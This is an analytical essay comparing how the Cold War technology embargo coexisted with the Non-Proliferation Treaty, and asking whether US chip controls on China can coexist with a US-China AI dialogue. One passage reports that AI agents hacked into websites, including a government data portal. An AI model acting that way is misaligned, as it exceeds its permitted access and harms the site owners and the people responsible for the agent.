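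Coe and Vaynman's evidence consists of documents from the negotiation and enforcement of the treaty, and a data set of how each superpower reacted when states failed to join it or comply with it. The reviewers report that the superpowers responded to suspicious nuclear activity in other states, pressed non-nuclear states to accept the treaty, and did not try to help or reassure governments that wanted the bomb. The Soviet warning about South Africa's test site in 1977 is an example of a response to suspicious activity. But parallel behavior is easier to document than to explain, and each power could have acted for separate reasons.

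### Did they fear the same countries?

The historian Leopoldo Nuti makes roughly this objection in Maddux and Macdonald's forum. He doubts that trouble with France and China turned the superpowers toward nonproliferation, and thinks Moscow's main concern was always Germany. He cites a study by Balazs Szalontai that quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations as saying "The treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought that even an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension.

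Soviet policy toward India followed that order of priorities. In 1967 and 1968, Indian criticism of the treaty irritated Moscow because it might encourage similar criticism in Bonn. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticize it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and an Indian bomb might help balance China.

American policy had the same weakness. After the Soviets invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, explained that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being". Moscow was willing at the time to tolerate a possible Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants. Nuti concludes that nonproliferation was a luxury for both superpowers when something more urgent came up.

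The two powers did not fear the same third parties equally. American officials worried about India when Soviet officials were thinking about West Germany. They could agree on the treaty because it was a general rule, which each could support without sharing the other's fears. Where their interests in a particular country clashed, each enforced the rule less strictly. The consultations could continue through the crises of the early 1980s partly because enforcement against friends was already negotiable.

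This version of the third-party explanation is weaker than the usual one, but it fits the record better. The superpowers did share a general interest in nonproliferation. Francis Gavin writes that they colluded because they shared a national interest in stopping other states, "friend and foe alike", from getting the bomb (introduction to another collection of reviews, Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues 2015, *Forum, No. 8*).

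According to one rival theory, superpower tension damages such cooperation. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends mostly on competition between countries that sell nuclear technology, and that the great powers can restrain these sellers less effectively when their own rivalry is more intense. She counts seven states that acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals, and only two between 1975 and 1990, after relations had improved.

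Gheorghe's broad pattern is right, but her periods are too long to settle the matter. The seven countries include the United States and the Soviet Union. Her calmer period also includes the years after the invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis, yet the nonproliferation consultations still went ahead. Her argument is more useful as a warning from the 1950s, when the two powers had just as much reason to fear proliferation in general but were competing too hard for client states to stop it together.

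### A treaty about something Moscow already had

The embargo largely did not withhold what the treaty governed. The NPT governed which countries could have nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had tested one before COCOM began work. An embargo on computers could delay Soviet weapons or make them worse, but it could not make the Soviet Union a non-nuclear state again. Moscow could therefore defend the treaty's central rule without agreeing to go without nuclear weapons itself.

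The separation was not complete, because nuclear materials and reactors were also on COCOM's list, which led to the quarrels over leftover uranium and Kaliningrad. The industrial list also covered goods that affected the quality of Soviet weapons. For example, the Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, and Lind and Mastanduno say these machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. The treaty did not limit the guidance or any other quality of the superpowers' weapons, so COCOM could deny such machines without contradicting anything Moscow had signed.

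Having nuclear weapons made it possible for the Soviet Union to be a co-guarantor, and its wish to restrain West Germany gave it a reason to become one. The weapons alone did not make a country cooperate, since France and China also counted as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty but did not join it until 1992. Eliza Gheorghe recounts in her review for Gavin and colleagues that in 1975 the Chinese vice-premier Ji Dengkui, citing Kissinger, told a Romanian colleague that treaties were pieces of paper that governments could tear up at any time.

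One might also object that coexistence required parity, and that a much weaker Soviet Union would have had to break the embargo before it could risk cooperating. Nuti makes the related argument that as the Soviets gradually achieved strategic parity, Washington was forced to give up sharing nuclear weapons with its allies and to stabilize relations with Moscow.

If parity means equal numbers, the stockpiles do not support the objection. The United States had 29,561 warheads at the end of the 1968 fiscal year, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of the Indian disarmament group CNDP, estimates that the Soviet Union had 9,399 that year. The table's American figure, 29,224, is about 1 percent below the official count, which lends some support to its American data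 but doesn't confirm the Soviet estimate.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 7.7 to 1 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | 5.1 to 1 |
| 1968 | 29,561 | 9,399 | 3.1 to 1 |

The United States had five times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when the two governments exchanged their first drafts of the treaty, and three times as many when they signed it. In the opening chapter of Potter and Bidgood's *Once and Future Partners*, William Potter traces the impetus for their cooperation to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the American lead was even larger.

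Nuti's argument still holds in a different form, because he also stresses mutual vulnerability. Warhead counts are a crude measure of what each superpower could do to the other, since they include short-range weapons that could never have reached it. By 1968 each could destroy a large part of the other's society, and the Soviet stockpile had nearly tripled in six years despite the embargo. Some minimum ability of this kind was probably necessary, because without it Moscow would have had good reason to see a freeze on nuclear weapons as a trap.

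The Soviet Union was well behind the United States, but the gap between the two superpowers and everyone else may have mattered more, because it gave both a privileged position to protect. In 1968 Britain, France and China had 351 warheads between them, on CNDP's figures, and the Soviet Union had almost 27 times as many. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) gives the two superpowers' share of all the warheads ever made as about 97 percent, including those built by post-Soviet Russia.

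### Rules that other countries had to follow

The superpowers gave up little under the treaty. In 1966, Soviet diplomats wanted compulsory inspections of other countries' reactors. Their own government later refused to allow inspectors at the Kaliningrad plant, even at the risk of losing it.

The superpowers' other obligations were also light. Article IV of the treaty promised civilian nuclear technology. According to Gheorghe's review, Dane Swango found that this was not much of a concession for Washington, which kept deciding on nuclear assistance according to its own wider interests, as it had before the treaty. Gavin doubts that either superpower took that promise, or the one about disarmament, very seriously.

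The Kaliningrad refusal is the closest evidence of how Moscow would have responded to a treaty that required inspections of Soviet sites. It suggests that Moscow would have rejected the treaty or demanded much larger concessions in return, and relief from the embargo would have been an obvious one. Foreign inspectors might also have been a problem because a government that was secretly collecting embargoed Western equipment presumably did not want Western-trained technicians walking around its plants. Inspections of Soviet sites would have conflicted with the embargo much more than the actual treaty did.

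Moscow lost some freedom to win customers with loose terms. But it could choose which obligations to accept and when, so it had less need to be compensated for them. In 1985, for example, it chose to open a few civilian plants to inspectors.

### Did it matter who handled what?

Potter and Bidgood put more weight on people. They wrote in War on the Rocks that the cooperation was "largely immune" to the political turmoil around it, and they credit the right mix of individuals and institutional advocates, along with the priority both governments gave to nonproliferation. They do not deny that interests mattered. Warburg's report on their book launch, written for the Middlebury Institute, where Potter and Bidgood work, takes as its starting point that leaders in both capitals thought proliferation served neither country.

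The institutional part of this argument suggests how the two policies could stay separate. ACDA existed to negotiate arms control and had no stake in computer sales. Officials who met the same Soviet counterparts for years had their own reasons to keep the talks going, and other offices handled disputes over export licenses. Neither side's negotiators could easily offer or demand a trade concession.

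Ignorance or bureaucratic distance cannot fully explain why the embargo and the cooperation coexisted. That explanation fits computers better than nuclear goods, where the same American agencies dealt with both policies in the 1970s. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, for instance, advised on the leftover uranium, and Kissinger deliberately softened the embargo to help the suppliers' talks. These officials knew the two policies were connected and managed the connection.

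There is less evidence about the Soviet side. Gromyko handled the treaty and the suppliers' talks, but it is not clear how closely he worked with the officials who bought Western technology. The leadership could stop negotiations when it wanted to, and it broke off the missile talks in 1983. It kept up the nonproliferation consultations, probably because it saw more value in them.

Good negotiators and durable agencies probably made the cooperation more productive once leaders had decided to allow it. They found wording for Article I and gaps in the trigger list that a less expert group might have missed. In the model, this would be a higher v. But having separate officials for trade and nonproliferation offered little protection against a deliberate decision to link the two.

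### What could Moscow do about the embargo?

The Soviet Union was too small a customer to do the West much economic harm in response to the embargo. Trade with the Warsaw Pact countries was at most 10 percent of COCOM members' overall trade, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Moscow could switch a contract from an American firm to a French one, but that punished one COCOM member by rewarding another. It did have some leverage where trade was concentrated, because Western Europe came to rely on certain imports from the Soviet Union, which was also a major market for some firms. This helps explain why European governments fought so hard for the gas pipeline.

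Moscow's inability to retaliate against the embargo is a weak explanation for its cooperation on nonproliferation. Washington wanted Soviet votes at the IAEA and in the London suppliers' group, and because Moscow had little economic leverage, it had more reason to make its cooperation conditional on easing the embargo.

Soviet economic weakness explains why the embargo lasted. The West could maintain it at little cost, so Western governments never faced a trade war that might have forced them to choose between the embargo and good relations with Moscow. There was no cycle of restrictions and counter-restrictions that could spread to other issues. Each trade dispute stayed fairly small, which indirectly helped the nuclear cooperation.

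If the Soviets had little else to bargain with and still did not use the nuclear talks as leverage against the embargo, that is further evidence that they valued the talks for their own sake. They may also have considered linking the two and decided that Washington would never give way.

### How much did the embargo deny?

The embargo's effectiveness also matters, because Moscow had more reason to fight an embargo that hurt it than a leaky one. Lind and Mastanduno argue that COCOM failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military equal, since the Soviets threatened NATO for four decades. But if the purpose was to preserve a Western lead in military technology, that lead did last, and export controls plausibly helped. They cite the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it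 delayed Soviet progress.

The few estimates of the delay disagree. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and had fallen to 4 to 6 years by the mid-1980s. It blamed the decline on Soviet acquisition of Western technology and relied on documents from a KGB engineer code-named Farewell.

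The later estimate is hard to believe if it describes Soviet industry as a whole. To cut the American lead from about eleven years to about five within a decade, the Soviets would have had to cover about sixteen years of American progress in ten. The estimate may instead describe the best chips that Soviet designers could get into a weapon, not what factories could produce in quantity. The Defense Department was also arguing for tighter controls at the time, so it had a reason to stress how much technology had leaked.

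A lot of embargoed technology did leak. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western technology, partly to improve Soviet production of integrated circuits. By the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers worldwide were working on this. About sixty agents at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley looked for chips and chip designs, and another hundred worked from the embassy in Tokyo. They bribed customs officials, placed agents in Western firms and set up dummy companies to receive goods.

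In 1982 John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, said that Soviet intelligence services had acquired about 75 percent of the Soviets' militarily significant Western technology, partly by open means. His figure covers only technology the Soviets obtained, and to judge the embargo one would need to know how much they wanted and failed to get. Another CIA official, Jan Herring, valued the chipmaking and chip design equipment they had obtained illegally at hundreds of millions of dollars.

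Western companies often helped the Soviet Union willingly. Firms based in the United States and West Germany contributed to its most advanced chip factory. Toshiba at first refused to sell the milling machines that later made Soviet submarines quieter, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. The French defended their sales by saying the machines were only "slightly above" COCOM's limits and that COCOM did not work very well anyway.

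Some useful technology reached the Soviet Union legally. Lind and Mastanduno write that there were thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. OTA counted fewer for 1974 to 1977, but the exceptions were certainly numerous. Other goods needed no exception. Officials considered the Western equipment used at the Kama River truck plant nonstrategic until the plant's trucks carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan.

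### Why stolen technology did not close the gap

The Soviets found it much easier to get Western technology than to use it. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar machine meant losing output and risking missing them. They had no competitors to fear and little to gain from a better product. Factories in different industries also had few direct connections, so a plant that needed purer chemicals or a special part could not simply find a new supplier.

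The armed forces avoided some of these problems because they had first claim on money, equipment and talented engineers. But civilian industry learned little from military work and contributed little to it. In the West, buyers of civilian electronics paid for many of the advances that the military later used.

Copying also left the Soviets behind, because by the time their engineers had taken a Western product apart and built a plant to make it, Western firms had moved on to something better. Hanson, who studied the chemical industry, found that imported equipment left the Soviets dependent on more imports. At one plant, the managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three counterclockwise turns.

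Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than COCOM did. They are probably right, though the two causes are hard to separate. A factory that buys a machine legally can also get training, spare parts and help with repairs, none of which come with a smuggled machine. The Bucy Report, published in the United States in 1976, argued that controls should concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how, because a rival learned less from a finished product than from knowing how to make it. The embargo was presumably most effective where it cut off this know-how and support, even when the machine itself got through.

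### Did the leaks make the embargo tolerable?

If Soviet agents could steal the most important items, Moscow had less to gain from an official end to the embargo and a weaker case for linking it to cooperation on nonproliferation. In the illustrative model, halving e from 4 to 2 raises the chance of success needed to justify a strike from 64 to 78 percent. Theft also gave the Soviets a way to respond to the embargo without endangering the treaty.

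If cooperation had depended on the embargo leaking, it should have been weakest when the embargo was tightest. The timing does not fit this very well. COCOM worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a fairly narrow embargo, and the Soviets negotiated the NPT in that period. Enforcement deteriorated mainly in the 1970s and 1980s. In the early 1980s, COCOM expanded its controls and refused exceptions while Moscow was proposing new nonproliferation work.

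The Soviet government assigned a thousand intelligence officers to collect embargoed technology, which also suggests that the embargo hurt. Theft was slow and expensive, and it rarely brought the training and maintenance that came with a legal sale. Soviet leaders may even have overestimated what free trade would do for them, since they had reason to blame Western restrictions for failures of their own planning system. In that case, they believed e was higher than it was.

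Leakage probably made the embargo easier to bear in the 1970s and 1980s, particularly for the military, which got the best of what the KGB collected. It cannot explain why Moscow wanted the treaty. In the 1960s the Soviet Union had fewer ways around the embargo, but it also wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, which Western computers could not have done.

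## What are the United States and China doing now about chips and AI risk?

On 19 November 2026, a new American rule tightening the chip controls on China took effect. President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day, and AI risk was one of their subjects. The United States also combined export controls with cooperation in 1968, when its threat over the British computer sale and the signing of the NPT came a few months apart. However, no agreement comparable to the NPT was ready to sign in Shenzhen.

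The controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, tightened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Biden administration widened them again in December 2024. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for chip exports worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing them case by case, with the US government taking a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In May, amid questions about whether Chinese firms were getting better chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia,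 BIS said such purchases had needed licenses since 2023, Quartz (2026) reported.

### A limit on rented computing power

Chinese companies could still rent time on advanced chips in other countries' data centers. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) calls this a loophole. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

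The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS explicit power over remote access, but it had not become law when the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote about it. The firm thought that making a chip export depend on who later uses a cloud service came close to the limits of BIS's authority. The November rule imposes this kind of condition on a much larger scale, so it may be open to challenge in court.

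BIS released the rule on 16 November as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after a newspaper reported his affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing called the spying accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think any secrets had leaked.

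Under the rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in China. The data center can be anywhere in the world. The same limit applies to customers from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip speed in US export rules. To calculate it, one multiplies the trillions of operations that a chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. Nvidia rates the fastest version of its H100 at about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, leaving out a shortcut called sparsity that the rule does not count. The limit therefore works out as follows:

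989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 servers with eight H100s each. The H200 has more memory but the same speed, so the limit allows the same number of them. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 333 would reach the limit. Leading developers train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips or more. A Chinese customer below the limit could run existing models and do a fair amount of research, but would struggle to train a competitive new model.

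Lawyers describe the limit slightly differently. Katten writes of computing power for "a" company from a restricted country, while Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) refers to "companies", which suggests that all of a data center's Chinese customers count together. On that reading, an operator with fifty small Chinese customers could exceed the limit even if no single customer did.

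When data centers share resources, BIS counts them together. It apparently counts unconnected ones separately, so a Chinese company might rent several hundred chips from each of several operators without anyone needing a license under the new limit. BIS says an older control already covers data center capacity that a Chinese company buys or mainly uses, which narrows this gap.

### How a hardware rule reaches a cloud service

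The rule restricts the movement of chips, but it is meant to restrict a service that customers can buy without moving anything. BIS therefore says that a change of customer can count as a new transfer of the chips. For example, if a data center in Germany takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips, that change requires a license, even though the chips don't move. Suppliers must warn buyers about this in writing.

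The rule also covers intermediaries. A Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts toward the limit, as does a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Suppliers have to find out what the data center's operator knows about its customers and their owners. If the operator won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

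The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users, but not anything that generates text, images or software. Katten found that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exemption by stating that operators of the exempt systems will need a license after 90 days.

Sellers also need a license to send advanced chips to almost any buyer in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. US-headquartered companies can still receive chips there without a license if the exporter reports the sales monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. BIS has said it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or stricter licensing. Unlike changes to COCOM's embargo, these terms did not need any ally's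 consent.

The new remote access rule is milder than the older ban on sales in one respect. BIS will consider remote access applications case by case, while it still presumes that it will refuse direct sales of the best chips to China. How much computing power China loses will depend on licensing decisions that BIS has yet to make. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended certain shipments to Chinese customers without waiting for those decisions, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

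### One dialogue with two names

The talks on AI risk came out of a series of summits that began in May, when Trump visited Beijing and the two governments adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai says that meeting gave AI a more practical place in the bilateral talks. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Beijing hoped to forestall new tariffs and export controls; if so, its respite from new chip controls lasted six months.

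Xi visited Washington in September, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The White House announced that the two countries had "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council wrote that they had agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both accounts say the dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Another exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Both also announce "a bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

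Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text continued to use "AI". The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that American statements about what the two sides agreed do not always match what China has accepted.

These are promises to talk and to set up a channel for warning each other. They do not limit the models either country may train or use, or provide for inspections. It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end.

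The channel could still be useful. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its AI agents, programs that do tasks online on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the breach was not a deliberate attack. A phone line would help with this even if the two countries agreed on nothing else.

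### What was said in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the most detailed statements about the next stage. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

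The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour. Xi spoke of building on recent progress and managing differences, and Trump told him they were "never going to have a problem" while both were in charge (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The main news about AI came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His statements, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the agreement's scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. The last version would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets once a person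 had ordered the attack, but the first would not.

Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. One-sided accounts also warrant caution. After the May summit, the White House said the presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Bessent may well have described the Shenzhen conversation accurately, but a remark in a television interview does not commit China to anything.

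| Subject | Where it appears | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Texts from both governments, September | A published commitment to talk |
| Incident channel | Texts from both governments, September | A published commitment to set one up, with "incident" still unclear |
| The name "super intelligence" | American text only | An American claim that the Chinese text does not bear out |
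| Sharing methods of testing models | Bessent's speech, 10 November | An American expectation |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | An American official's account of a private conversation |

In the same interview, Bessent defended the chip controls. He said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, and that remote access "has been curtailed". He saw no conflict between the controls and the military understanding. Bessent had worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials before the September summit, and his department then helped direct the chip rule. Because the same department worked on both policies, any failure to link them is unlikely to result from separate American agencies handling them, as it may partly have in the Cold War.

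### Beijing protests and then waits

China objected the day after BIS released the rule. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He promised "necessary" steps without naming any. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry also accused Washington of violating what the leaders had agreed and warned of countermeasures if it went ahead. Xinhua's account of Guo's remarks contains no threat to leave the AI dialogue.

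China could easily have retaliated within days by letting its suspension of an export ban expire, but it extended the suspension. In December 2024, in response to Biden's chip controls, it had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. It then suspended the ban for a year under a trade truce, until 27 November 2026. On 24 November, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The extension also covers superhard materials and stricter reviews of graphite exports.

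Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), cautioned that the extension does not end China's export controls. Exporters still need ordinary licenses, and China still forbids sales to American military users. She noted that the suspension's new end date roughly matches that of the wider trade truce, which runs until 10 January.

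Chinese analysts explained the restraint as patience. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted and still had "many options". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, and that the dispute could escalate again if the next American measure went further. Xi also has a domestic reason to want calm, since he faces a major party congress in 2027.

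Other events make the extension hard to interpret. Nvidia had reinstated Huang, a prominent advocate of selling chips to China, on 23 November after Trump lobbied for his return. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called the reinstatement a huge victory for the Chinese, although he thought they had probably planned the extension before it. The extension therefore shows that Beijing did not want the chip rule to end the truce in November, but it is much weaker evidence of how China will react once BIS starts refusing licenses.

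The United States added another dispute on 25 November by announcing plans for new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, with a 20 percent rate for China. A Chinese spokesman called for dialogue and said China reserved the right to respond.

Trump and Xi could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. On 4 December he told reporters only that Russia and China would be represented "in some way", according to *Τραμπ* on the Greek site myportal.gr. The tariff truce needs a decision soon, which may leave little time for AI.

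So far, the United States and China have continued their AI dialogue despite the US chip rule. China has protested against the rule, and the United States has not softened it. But the two countries have no agreement that limits AI, and neither has offered to guarantee one to the rest of the world. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The dialogue and the rule have also coexisted for only a few weeks. Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, and by then both the trade truce and the mineral suspension will have run out unless the two governments extend them.

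## Do the Cold War conditions hold for AI chips?

If an AI agreement limited the United States and China themselves, most of the conditions that let the embargo and the NPT coexist would be missing. An agreement that limited only third parties would come closer to the Cold War case. Having separate officials for the two policies is no help this time, since the US Treasury has worked on both the chip rule and the incident channel. The other explanations break down into five conditions:

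| Condition | NPT during the COCOM embargo | AI agreement limiting only third parties | AI agreement limiting both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both powers already have what the agreement governs | Yes | Probably, if it governs models about as capable as today's | No, if it governs more capable ones |
| Denial leaves that in place | Largely | Largely | No |
| Both fear the same third parties | In general, but not country by country | Unclear, especially for China | Each mainly fears the other |
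| Inspections fall on other countries | Yes | Possibly | No |
| The embargoed country has little economic leverage | Yes | No | No |

### How far behind is China?

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb before COCOM began work, so the embargo could not stop it from becoming a nuclear power. China's position in AI is less secure because the best models go out of date within months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o4-mini, released eight months earlier, scored 144.9. A more recent estimate, in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, puts the gap at six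 and a half months.

The true gap may be larger, because Epoch dates each model from its public release. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It adds two months to account for this, which brings the gap to about nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap may reach nine months.

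Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap in performance. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a few percent can still mean a lag of many months. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored about 5 percent below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the same month, yet OpenAI had reached V3.2's level more than seven months earlier.

The gap in computing power is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. That is about 7 to 1, close to the American lead in warheads in 1962 and more than twice the lead in 1968. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones,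 even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours applies that figure to the two countries as a whole, which is probably too high.

Judging by these shares, China also seems to have less of a privileged position to protect than the Soviet Union, which had far more warheads than the three smaller nuclear powers combined. China has 10 percent of AI computing power, less than the 18 percent located outside the United States and China. The comparison is rough, because American companies own some of the data centers in that 18 percent.

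### Does China already have what an agreement would govern?

China's models have stayed closer to the frontier than its computing power would suggest, partly because Chinese companies learn from American ones. Epoch AI lists three ways for a lab with less computing power to keep up:

- It can develop better algorithms and data faster than its richer rivals.
- It can copy their innovations.
- It can use their models, for instance by training its own model on their output.

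The Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-to-1 advantage in computing power should by itself give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but that China recovers about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. ChinaTalk suspects that other ways of following the leader, such as buying last year's training data cheaply, narrow the gap a little more.

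American companies are trying to stop this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards last, the gap could grow toward 13 months. China's place near the frontier therefore depends partly on American companies being unable to protect their work.

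"Having" the technology is also harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. The NPT could define a nuclear-weapon state as one that had set off a nuclear explosion, a visible event, before a certain date. AI has no such event, so negotiators would have to choose a level of capability. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos, released in 2026, as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and reports that China is expected to match it within months. An agreement to keep models like Mythos from third parties could treat both the US and China as established powers. If the agreement aimed to prevent much more powerful systems, neither country would have them yet, though the US would probably be closer.

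### Chips are what an agreement would count

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are mainly about advanced AI rather than semiconductors. Advanced AI needs enormous computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 processors, and some experts expect the largest models of 2030 to need millions.

An agreement to limit the most capable AI would therefore probably limit computing power, at least in part. The American rule of November 2026 already measures computing power in TPP, and an agreement could use the same unit. The United States would be asking China to accept a limit on computing power while already withholding it from China.

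The Soviet Union stayed in the NPT even though COCOM also restricted nuclear goods, such as the Kaliningrad reactor. But it already had its own reactors, uranium and thousands of warheads, none of which the treaty limited, and the Kaliningrad reactor would mostly have given it electricity. A shortage of advanced chips, by contrast, limits a country's ability to train large models.

SALT II is a better example for those who make this objection. It would have limited both superpowers' missiles and bombers while COCOM was withholding computers and machine tools that could have improved the Soviet ones. But by the time the treaty was signed in 1979, the Soviet Union had built a missile force about as large as the American one despite the embargo, and the treaty gave both sides the same overall ceiling. China has not reached a similar rough equality with the United States in computing power.

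### Do the controls slow China down?

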